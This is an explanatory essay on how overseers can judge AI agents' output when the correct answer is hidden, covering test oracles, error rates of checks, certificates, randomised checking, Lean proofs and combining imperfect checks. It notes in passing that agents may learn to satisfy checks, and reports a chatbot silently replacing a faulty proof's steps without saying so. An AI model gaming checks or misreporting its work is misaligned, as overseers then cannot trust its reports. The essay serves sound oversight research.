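# Verifying the Work of AI Agents Without an Oracle

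## Judging work when the right answer is hidden

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and looking things up, and then hands over a result. Somebody has to decide what to do with that result, usually without being able to see whether it is correct. Software testers met the same difficulty decades earlier and called it the oracle problem. An oracle is a reliable way to tell whether a given output is correct. Without an oracle, people rely on checks that stand in for one, such as test results, a colleague's review or a second model's verdict. Researchers disagree about how accurate these checks are, whether several of them fail on the same cases, what happens once agents learn to satisfy them, and whether anyone can measure their error rates without knowing the right answers.

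Suppose a railway company asks a coding agent to repair a payment service that sometimes charges a customer twice when a request times out and the browser sends it again. The agent edits the code, adds three tests, runs the whole test suite and reports that it has fixed the bug. Every test passes. The new code ignores a second charge of the same amount to the same card within one minute. This stops the double charges, but a passenger who buys a ticket and then an identical one for a friend twenty seconds later now gets the second ticket free. The tests miss this fault because none of them covers two separate, identical purchases within a minute.

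The engineer who decides whether the change goes live sees the edited lines, the passing tests and the agent's summary. She does not see the ground truth, which is whether the change is correct, regardless of whether anyone knows. She might still catch the fault by reading the forty lines with the right question in mind, but people in her position often don't. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread such evidence when they had it. The study is too small to estimate how often working engineers miss such defects, but its findings agree with a preliminary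 study of 12 users, who accepted plausible output without much scrutiny and recognised the lapse only afterwards.

The passing tests are also weaker evidence than they look. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out, about agent-produced software, that a test needs both an input and a judgment of whether the output is correct. The railway's suite lacked the input, while many tests that agents write don't judge the output. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examines test code in agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) and finds that 18% to 67% of new test files, depending on the agent, had a strong oracle, which is roughly a real assertion about what the program should do. A file without one can pass simply because the program ran.

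### What the overseer can do

The engineer in this case is the overseer, the person or system that decides what to do with the agent's output. Her oversight policy is the rule she uses to decide, whether or not she has written it down. She has four options. She can accept the change and put it to use. She can reject it, either discarding it or sending it back. She can review it, which means spending more time or compute to gather evidence before she decides, for example by reading the code for an hour or running another round of tests. Or she can escalate, passing the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority. Escalation only works if there is such a person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role that owns each decision, since otherwise no escalation can end in a decision that someone is accountable for.

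*READY or Not* (2026), on agents in business use, describes a simple oversight rule that accepts finished work when an observable score reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to human review. The reliability of the combined system depends on the share of work that skips review, how often that work is right, and how often review ends in a correct result. Two equally accurate agents can therefore lead to different reliability if the score separates right work from wrong better for one than for the other. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time, and the rule sends 30% of each agent's work to reviewers who settle 95% of their cases correctly. If the first agent's score is informative, so that 98% of its unreviewed work is right, the combined system is right 97.1% of the time. If the second agent's score carries no information, 80% of its unreviewed work is right and the combined figure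 is 84.5%.

That calculation also assumes the reviewers' 95% figure. *READY or Not* allows the figure to be either measured or assumed, and if it is assumed, the reliability claimed for the system depends on that assumption.

Policy-visible evidence is everything the oversight policy can use to make a decision. For the railway, it includes the edited lines, the test results, the agent's summary, the written task and perhaps the agent's record on earlier tasks. It usually doesn't include ground truth, so if a correct change and an incorrect one present the same evidence, no rule can distinguish them. The overseer can get better evidence, or she can choose the option that suits the mix of correct and incorrect work that would present the evidence she has. Reviewers also may not look at the evidence available to them, which is why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to record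 how often reviewers approve work without opening it.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives an example workflow in which a human approver accepts, rejects or escalates a proposed repair, and an auditing agent later checks that a recorded approval preceded the repair. This check establishes that somebody approved the repair, but nothing in the record shows whether they were right to approve it.

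### Hidden from the agent, or hidden from everyone

In much of the research on AI agents, a "hidden" answer can mean two different things. In a training environment or a benchmark, the designers withhold the answer from the agent, but the grader has it. In deployment, nobody involved in the decision has the answer.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, give a clear example of the examination kind. They built 1,686 environments in which an agent receives a dataset and a hypothesis to test. In one, the agent must find out whether the count of influenza-like illness in one age group helps predict the total count at a fixed lag of some weeks. A verifier, meaning a program or model that returns a verdict on an output, holds the reference answers, the permitted tolerances and a graph of the analysis steps that a sound answer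 requires. The agent sees none of this, and the researchers scanned every prompt for leaks. They describe the hidden material as lying outside the "policy context", where "policy" has its usual meaning in reinforcement learning, the trained agent itself. (An oversight policy belongs to the overseer, and what it can see is another matter.)

Even here, someone had to produce the grader's reference values, which Xu and colleagues did by running a reference analysis on each dataset. Ten domain experts reviewed the general design of the verifiers but did not measure how often the verdicts were right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that progress accepted by the environment is a proxy for scientific quality. For training, though, the proxy is fixed and known, and any agent can be scored against it.

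A benchmark run of *Argus* (2026), a system that divides long tasks among several model-driven roles, shows the difference in practice. One role, the Engineer, does the work, and another, the Reviewer, inspects it, except on lower-risk tasks where the Engineer may approve its own work. The run covered 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repairs with official acceptance tests. The Reviewer inspected 466 of them, accepting 388 on first review, sending 43 back and declaring 35 blocked. The Engineer reviewed its own work on the other 265. About 78% of all 731 tasks passed the official tests, including 34 of the 43 that the Reviewer had sent back.

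Some subtraction gives a number that the published account leaves implicit. About 160 tasks failed the official tests. At most 35 of those were blocked and 9 had gone back for revision, so at least 110 or so must lie among the 653 that passed self-review or the Reviewer's first inspection. That is roughly one in six. Anyone can work this out because the benchmark comes with an official verifier. In deployment the internal verdicts would have been all there was, and the 653 would have looked alike. (The official tests are a check as well, and may themselves be wrong on some tasks.)

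### The oracle assumption

The term "test oracle" goes back to work by William Howden in 1978, according to the survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015). The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker gave the classic statement of the problem in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She observed that testing theory routinely assumes that the tester, or some external mechanism, can accurately decide whether a program's output is correct. She called this the oracle assumption and argued that it is often unrealistic. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* quotes her view that it is unusual for an oracle "to be pragmatically attainable or even to exist".

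Elaine Weyuker calls a program non-testable if there is no oracle for it, or if deciding whether its output is correct would take extraordinary effort. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a lot of agent work can be checked in principle, but doing so could take someone a month.

She distinguished three classes of such programs. Some are written to find an answer that nobody knows. Others produce too much output for anyone to verify all of it in practice. In the third class, the tester misunderstands what the program is supposed to do, and so compares its output with the wrong specification, or statement of what the work should achieve. All three have counterparts among agents' tasks. Estimating an unknown physical quantity belongs to the first class, and rewriting two thousand files overnight belongs to the second. The railway engineer's task belongs to the third if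 she has come to think of it as "no second identical charge within a minute" when the company wanted one charge per purchase.

Weyuker still saw a use for testing in these cases, because a tester often has a partial oracle and can recognise some answers as wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a tester can reject a program's report that a large company has total assets of $300. But a partial oracle can't confirm that an answer is right. A reported figure of several hundred million dollars could be off by half without raising suspicion.

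Another method is the pseudo-oracle, which Weyuker developed with Davis. A second team independently writes a program for the same task, and the tester runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong. Matching results justify more confidence only to the extent that the two teams were unlikely to make the same mistake. The same limit applies to voting among many independent programs.

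Judging from her classification, I think the tester with a misconception is in the worst position, because he wrongly believes he has an oracle. The other testers know what they lack and can be cautious. This one accepts wrong outputs and rejects right ones with full confidence, and running more tests against the same mistaken specification only makes him more certain.

Practitioners took little notice of the paper at first. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* dates wider recognition of the problem to a 1998 conference talk by Doug Hoffman, who argued that even a test with a stated expected result can mislead. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 after ten hours passes the test, although it is plainly broken. A test can also fail a network printer that works correctly but misses its one-minute deadline because another computer got to it first. No one can write down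 the complete state of a machine before and after a test, so Hoffman considered both kinds of mistake inevitable and all oracles heuristics, meaning useful rules that are sometimes wrong.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four categories by where the judgment of correctness comes from. The last column shows how these categories apply to the railway's payment service.

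| Category | Source of the judgment | Publications | In the railway case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specified | A formal statement of the required behaviour | 317 | A written rule: exactly one charge per order number |
| Derived | Other material, such as documentation, earlier versions or a second implementation | 245 | The old version charged for both tickets and the new one charges for one |
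| Implicit | General knowledge that certain events are faults | 76 | A crash or a hang, neither of which occurs |
| No automatable oracle | A human being, whose effort the research tries to reduce | 56 | The engineer inspects a sample of transactions |

One derived oracle, the metamorphic relation, suits hidden answers particularly well. It is a relation that must hold between several runs of the same program. For example, e^a multiplied by e^(−a) must equal 1, so a tester who knows neither value can still catch errors in a program that computes exponentials. For the payment service, buying two tickets must cost twice as much as buying one. A test of that relation exposes the agent's mistake, and the tester can write it without knowing the right balance on any account. The tester does have to think of the relation, and Barr and colleagues regard finding such relations automatically as the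 main difficulty of the method.

Agents add a difficulty that these categories don't fully capture. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the same request can have many acceptable responses, and that acceptability may depend on who is asking. A product manager and a technical lead, for example, may need different answers. A check therefore has to allow legitimate variation while still catching real failures, and making it stricter catches more failures but also rejects more good work. For generated programs, *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) proposes claiming only that the code passes a named and reproducible oracle for a given specification, not that it is correct absolutely. The railway's change supports a claim of that form because it passes the named suite.

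### What an acceptance is worth

A check can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) concludes from the possibility of such errors that validating the oracle becomes part of the testing problem. Barr and colleagues define the ideal check by comparison with an imaginary ground-truth oracle that always gives the right answer, which they note nobody has except in the most trivial cases. A check is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that it makes no false acceptances, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so that it makes no false rejections. In general, no test oracle is both sound and complete.

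The overseer, however, wants to know something that neither rate tells her: of the work that the check has accepted, how much is correct? The answer depends also on the base rate, the share of the agent's work that was correct before anyone checked it. Write p for the base rate, r for the false rejection rate and a for the false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

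share of accepted work that is correct = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

The formula divides the amount of correct work that gets through by the total amount that gets through. *Argus* uses the same formula for its Reviewer and notes that review raises the share of correct work whenever the check accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than incorrect ones. A check can meet this condition even when much of the work it accepts is wrong.

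If 800 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a check with a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 30% will accept 760 correct outputs and 60 incorrect ones. Of the 820 accepted outputs, 92.7% are therefore correct. The check will reject the other 180 outputs, 40 of which are correct, so about 22% of its rejections are mistakes.

In this example, false acceptances affect the quality of accepted work more than false rejections do. Halving false acceptances raises the share of accepted work that is correct from 92.7% to 96.2%, while eliminating false rejections raises it only to 93.0%.

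The base rate, or how often the agent is right, matters more than either. If the agent is right half the time, only 76% of the work that the same check accepts is correct. If the agent is right one time in five, the figure is 44%, so most of the accepted work is wrong. An overseer who has learned to trust a test suite on easy tasks can therefore lose most of its protection when the agent gets harder ones, even if the suite hasn't changed.

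These calculations all start from p, r and a, which the overseer doesn't know in deployment. She can count how often the check accepts work, but very different situations produce the same acceptance rate, such as the 82% in the first example.

| Work correct before checking | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Accepted, of 1,000 | Wrong among the accepted | Accepted work that is correct |
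| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5% | 30% | 820 | 60 | 92.7% |
| 82% | 0% | 0% | 820 | 0 | 100% |
| 55% | 0% | 60% | 820 | 270 | 67.1% |

The second row describes a perfect check on a fairly good agent, and the third describes a mediocre agent with a check that accepts most of its mistakes. They look the same because the acceptance rate, p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a, gives one equation with three unknowns. Checking ten thousand outputs would measure the 82% more precisely but would not separate the unknowns. That requires more information, either from a costly trusted judgment on a sample of the work or from assumptions about how several checks relate to one another, and there are formal limits on what the assumptions alone can deliver.

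Whether to review accepted outputs depends on the row. Suppose that a full review takes one hour and finds any error there is. Skipping it saves that hour but sometimes lets a mistake into use. In the first row, about one accepted output in fourteen is wrong, so skipping reviews saves time overall as long as a mistake takes less than about fourteen hours to fix. In the second row, a review would find nothing. In the third, almost one accepted output in three is wrong, so skipping saves time only if a mistake takes less than about three hours to fix. If tracing and correcting the free tickets takes the railway a day's work, the engineer should accept changes without review in the first situation and review every accepted change in the third, even though her acceptance count is 820 in both.

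## The view that work should be made cheap to check

With a sound check, one that never accepts incorrect work, the engineer would not have to worry about how often the agent is right. Sound or very nearly sound checks exist for some kinds of work, and many of them take far less effort than doing the work again. This is the reason for the view that an overseer should ask for an answer that comes with evidence she can easily check.

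Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to research how to make AI behave as people intend (alignment), while people judged the results. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he gives five reasons for expecting this plan to work. One is that evaluation is easier than generation, which he calls "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research. If he is right, people can supervise a system whose ideas are better than their own, because recognising a good idea takes less ability than having it.

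The principle has exceptions. One that came up in the discussion at a talk, Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, is that signing your name is much easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. For Leike, what matters is whether the principle fails for the tasks people care about, and he claims that it holds for academic research. He has also called it an open question how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for example when someone has to judge code without running it. (John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the principle more broadly.)

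In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei made a narrower claim, his "verifier's law": the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His essay, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, starts from the observation that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. In his announcement of the essay, which OKX reposted, he says that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking sometimes takes more work than doing the task, as when someone has to confirm every fact in an article. The blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists the five properties that make a task verifiable in Wei's sense: the answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many candidate answers can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and the score can rank answers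 as well as pass or fail them.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. They can write an answer key for a set of competition problems, or a thorough test suite for a program. Only the test suite remains useful in deployment, and its quality depends on how well its authors anticipated what could go wrong.

### Certificates and random challenges

Computer scientists have studied evidence that needs no such foresight since the 1970s. Suppose the railway asks an agent whether 40 drivers can cover next week's 900 trains without breaking the rules on rest. If the answer is yes, the agent can provide a roster as proof, which computer scientists call a certificate. Even if finding the roster took days, a short program can confirm that every train has a driver and every driver gets enough rest. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes"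 answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that for some of these problems, finding a certificate is much harder than checking one, though nobody has proved it.

The overseer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the roster, because even a cleverly designed bad roster fails the check. But a roster can only certify that 40 drivers are enough. If the agent reports that 40 are too few, it is making a claim about every possible roster, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for all claims of this kind. Similarly, an engineer can confirm that a payment service has a bug by running it once on an input that charges a customer twice, but showing that no such input exists is much harder.

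Randomness makes more claims cheap to check. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two large matrices (square tables of numbers) without multiplying them. An agent receives matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C that it claims is AB. The overseer then:

1. picks a vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability
2. computes Br, and multiplies A by the result to get A(Br)
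3. computes Cr
4. rejects C if A(Br) and Cr differ

A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has some nonzero entry D_ij. Entry i of Dr is D_ij r_j plus terms that depend only on the other entries of r. Whatever those entries are, at most one of the two possible values of r_j makes the total zero. So a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and usually fails within a few rounds.

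A small example reaches that limit. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the overseer misses the error. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so she catches it. She also catches it with (1, 1) but misses it with (0, 0), so she misses the error with two of the four vectors.

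A wrong matrix product has at most one chance in 1,048,576 of passing 20 independent rounds of checking. Each round takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² steps for n × n matrices, while multiplying the matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³. For n = 10,000, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, while the schoolbook method takes about a trillion.

The bound holds for every wrong product, even one an adversary designed, as long as the overseer picks r after the agent has committed to C. If the agent knew r in advance, it could choose a wrong C that agrees with AB on that vector. A test suite has no comparable bound, because its false acceptance rate depends on which mistakes the agent makes.

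Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea in 1989. Their program checker takes a program P, an input x and the output P(x), and may run P on other inputs of its own choosing. The checker almost certainly accepts if P is correct on every input, and almost certainly rejects if P(x) is wrong. If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either. Acceptance is therefore evidence that P(x) is right, but it doesn't show that P is correct in general. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to run faster than any known method of solving the problem, so that it couldn't solve the problem again and repeat the program's mistake.

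In one of their examples, P receives two networks, G and H, and reports that they differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. To check this, the checker secretly picks G or H by a coin toss, scrambles its labels, and asks P whether the scrambled network came from G. If G and H differ, a correct P always gives the right answer. If they are the same, the scrambled copy carries no information about the toss, so P can only guess and is wrong half the time. Repeating the test twenty times again brings the chance of missing a false report below one in a million. The checker can therefore test the claim that no relabelling exists with little work, which a certificate like the roster doesn't obviously allow.

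The coin-toss trick comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and any prover must have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

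Suppose a prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial f over all the ways of setting its 100 variables to 0 or 1. The polynomial has degree at most 3 in each variable, and all arithmetic is modulo a prime close to 2^61. The sum has too many terms for the checker to add up, so it asks the prover for a polynomial g in the first variable alone, which should equal f summed over the other 99. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, picks a random number s, and asks the prover to justify the value g(s) in the same way, with one variable fewer. After 100 rounds, the checker only has to compute f at a single point. A prover who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so unless s is one of those points, the prover has another false value to justify in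 the next round. The chance that the checker accepts a false total is below one in 10^15.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that protocols of this sort exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include deciding who wins from a given position in many board games. (Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, extends the idea to claims in ordinary language.) An overseer gets these guarantees only for claims that are exactly defined.

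### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematics has exact definitions, but mathematicians write most proofs in prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof without an expert. An author, human or AI, states a theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, often with the help of programs that search for missing steps. Lean expands this into a fully explicit proof in which every step applies one of a few basic rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Nobody has to trust the author or the search programs, because the kernel rejects the proof if they make a mistake. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of seminar notes,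 explains that the trusted part is kept weak because it has to settle only small steps. Other people can also write their own kernels and use them to check the same proof.

A reader still has to make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step. Both are easy to look for, but it is much harder to tell whether the formal statement expresses what the author meant. Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0, for instance, and subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a paper can mean something different in Lean. The railway's engineer would have the same problem. If somebody proved that the new code never makes two identical charges within a minute, the kernel would accept the proof even though passengers would still get free tickets.

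Experts make such mistakes fairly often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people formalised by hand and then reviewed. The team later used AI models to search for errors and found mistakes in 11 of the formalisations, which human reviewers had missed even though they were checking only the statements. In 7 other cases the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team fixed every problem it confirmed, and nobody has reported another since the release. FormalConjectures, a larger public collection, held 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes to incorrect formalisations.

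A second gap lies between the formal proof and the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a faulty proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot used the right factors instead, without saying so, and returned a valid proof. The Lean code compiled even though the written argument was wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found similar mismatches in the solution OpenAI announced in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one lemma, the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker.

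Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Even if the proofs differ, a faithful formal statement and a valid Lean proof are enough for an overseer who only needs to know that the theorem is true, though they may not be if she wants to reuse a lemma from page 95.

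### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The release is a good test of the view because some results came with Lean proofs and others with only prose.

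OpenAI had set itself a higher standard in August, when the model formalised all ten arguments for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This let outsiders who couldn't judge the mathematics discuss how the results were guaranteed. For example, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, claims no authority to judge the results and discusses only how OpenAI guaranteed them. The certificates didn't show that the results were novel, however, and experts told Scientific American that two of the ten used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

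In October, only some of the results had formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository in late November, gives 42% of the main results. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since OpenAI has said that it will keep adding formalisations.

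*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 families with prominent problems and recorded their status on 11 October. Nineteen were labelled as having their headline result covered by Lean. In five others, Lean covered only companion material. The table shows some of the best-known claims.

| Problem | Roughly, what OpenAI claims | Lean proof of the headline result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately | Yes |
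| Irrationality exponent of π | Fractions cannot approximate π unusually well | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps at most | Yes |
| Mahler conjectures | A lower bound on the volume of a convex body times that of its dual | Symmetric case only |
| Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals | No algorithm decides whether polynomial equations have rational solutions | No |
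| Hodge conjecture, a special case | Certain geometric features of some varieties come from algebraic pieces | No |
| Kakeya problem in four dimensions | A set with a unit segment in every direction has full dimension | No |

These are labels from the release and from AI-assisted readings of its files. Xie did not compile any of the Lean code, and the repository's catalogue listed the review status as "unchecked".

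Errors in the prose came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, but Infobae credits outside experts.

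Progress since then has been slow wherever it depends on people reading. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unchecked in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and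 worries most about those not verified in Lean.

The most systematic evidence on the prose comes from a checking tool called OSVerify. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written by the tool's developers, reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including work on the four-dimensional Kakeya problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The preprints may not all belong to the October release, and the developers are assessing their own tool. Still, the result suggests that the details of a model's written proof are unreliable even when the theorem is true. That is a real obstacle for Xie, who wants to extract lemmas and constructions for use elsewhere.

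Formal proofs can also contain results that nobody asked for. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, New Scientist reported on 4 December that outside researchers had found, in a published OpenAI proof, the solution to a harder problem about the complexity of circuits than the one the model was working on. Lean could check that the steps were valid, but people had to notice that those steps also solved the harder problem.

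### Work without a formal specification

Most tasks people give agents are unlike proving a theorem. Nobody has a formal definition of a good market analysis, a readable manual or a payment service that treats customers fairly, so a proof kernel can't check them. Advocates of making work easy to check reply that people can break such tasks into parts and define some of those parts exactly, or ask for the work in a different form. For example, an agent that writes a report could attach to each figure the passage it came from. The reader would then compare the figure with the passage instead of searching the literature, which would remove much of the effort in Wei's example of the fact-checked article.

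The best evidence for this reply comes from mathematics, and most of it is recent. Quanta Magazine reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta, which claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, was full of errors. By early September, Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and experts were satisfied with the result. In November the company said that the same job now took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. Translating a very large amount of prose into checkable form is therefore no longer the obstacle it was even at the start of 2026.

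But mathematicians had spent decades making those definitions exact before AI agents existed. There is much less evidence for work with a vague purpose, and most of it consists of examples. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that even within alignment research, the field Leike had in mind, some parts seem easier to evaluate than others.

Decomposition also requires each check to be very reliable. Suppose an analysis has 50 steps and each step has a 1% chance of containing an error that its check accepts. If the errors are independent, about 40% of such analyses will contain at least one. Running Freivalds' check 50 times would add hardly any risk, but relying 50 times on a reviewer who misses one error in ten would add much more. The step from the parts to the overall conclusion must also be checked. In Lean the kernel does this, because the proof of the theorem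 has to use the lemmas exactly as stated. A market analysis has no such mechanism, so its recommendation may not follow even if every section is accurate.

The railway's task is easier to reshape than most. The engineer could ask for code that makes exactly one charge per order number, together with a formal proof of that property. She would then judge one sentence instead of forty lines of code. She would still need to find out where the order numbers come from, because if the browser creates a new one each time it resends a request, the customer pays twice even though the proof is valid.

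## The view that many imperfect checks can stand in for one perfect one

A proof that the new code makes one charge per order number doesn't show where the order numbers come from. To check that, the engineer could replay old requests that browsers had sent twice, ask a second agent to review the change, or compare a day's charges with the tickets issued that day. Any of these might miss a fault, but if she requires all three to pass, a fault gets through only when all of them miss it. On this view, no single check has to be reliable, as long as the overseer can combine several that tend to fail on different cases.

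Safety engineers have long combined several imperfect barriers, a practice they call defence in depth. In a nuclear power station, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a concrete building encloses the vessel, so a leak has to get past every barrier to reach the public. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. OpenAI lists defence in depth among the principles of its safety work. On the narrower problem of judging a model's answers, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that many weak verifiers together can largely stand in for a perfect one, with very few known answers to calibrate them.

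### What three independent checks can achieve

Suppose an overseer has three checks, each with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Suppose also that they err independently, so an error by one doesn't make the others more likely to err on the same output. If she requires all three to accept, incorrect work gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But correct work passes all three with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so she rejects 14.3% of it, compared with 5% under a single check.

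She could instead go with the majority. Incorrect work then gets through if exactly two checks err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation gives a false rejection rate of 0.7%. A majority vote therefore has lower error rates of both kinds than a single check, while requiring all three to accept lets through much less incorrect work but rejects more correct work. The table applies each rule to 10,000 outputs, of which 8,000 are correct.

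| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accepted, of 10,000 | Wrong among the accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check alone | 10% | 5% | 7,800 | 200 |
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 14.3% | 6,861 | 2 |
| At least two must accept | 2.8% | 0.7% | 7,998 | 56 |
| At least one must accept | 27.1% | 0.01% | 8,541 | 542 |

With more checks, a majority vote can make both kinds of error rare. A majority vote of nine independent checks of the same quality would let through about 0.09% of incorrect work and reject about 3 in 100,000 correct outputs. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result about juries in 1785. If jurors err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

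An overseer who can also send work for review doesn't have to choose between these rules, because the split in the votes shows her which outputs are doubtful.

| Checks that accept | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 6,859 | 2 |
| Two | 1,083 | 54 |
| One | 57 | 486 |
| None | 1 | 1,458 |

She can accept an output when all three checks accept it, reject it when none does, and review the 1,680 outputs on which they disagree. If her reviews are always right, she makes three mistakes in 10,000 decisions and reviews about a sixth of the work.

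These figures hold only if the checks err independently. If the three checks missed the same 10% of incorrect work, requiring all three to accept would still let that 10% through. People who hold this view therefore look for checks that work in different ways, and have developed three main methods of combining them.

### Several versions of the same work

In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification without communicating with each other. The programs run side by side, and a comparison routine looks for differences. Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, from a few years later, uses a second program to find errors during testing. Chen and Avizienis wanted the versions to keep running in service, so that a system with three or more could outvote a faulty one and continue. The specification therefore has to define the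 points at which the programs submit results for comparison, the format of those results, and what happens if they differ. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that using independent teams would greatly reduce the chance of two versions containing the same fault.

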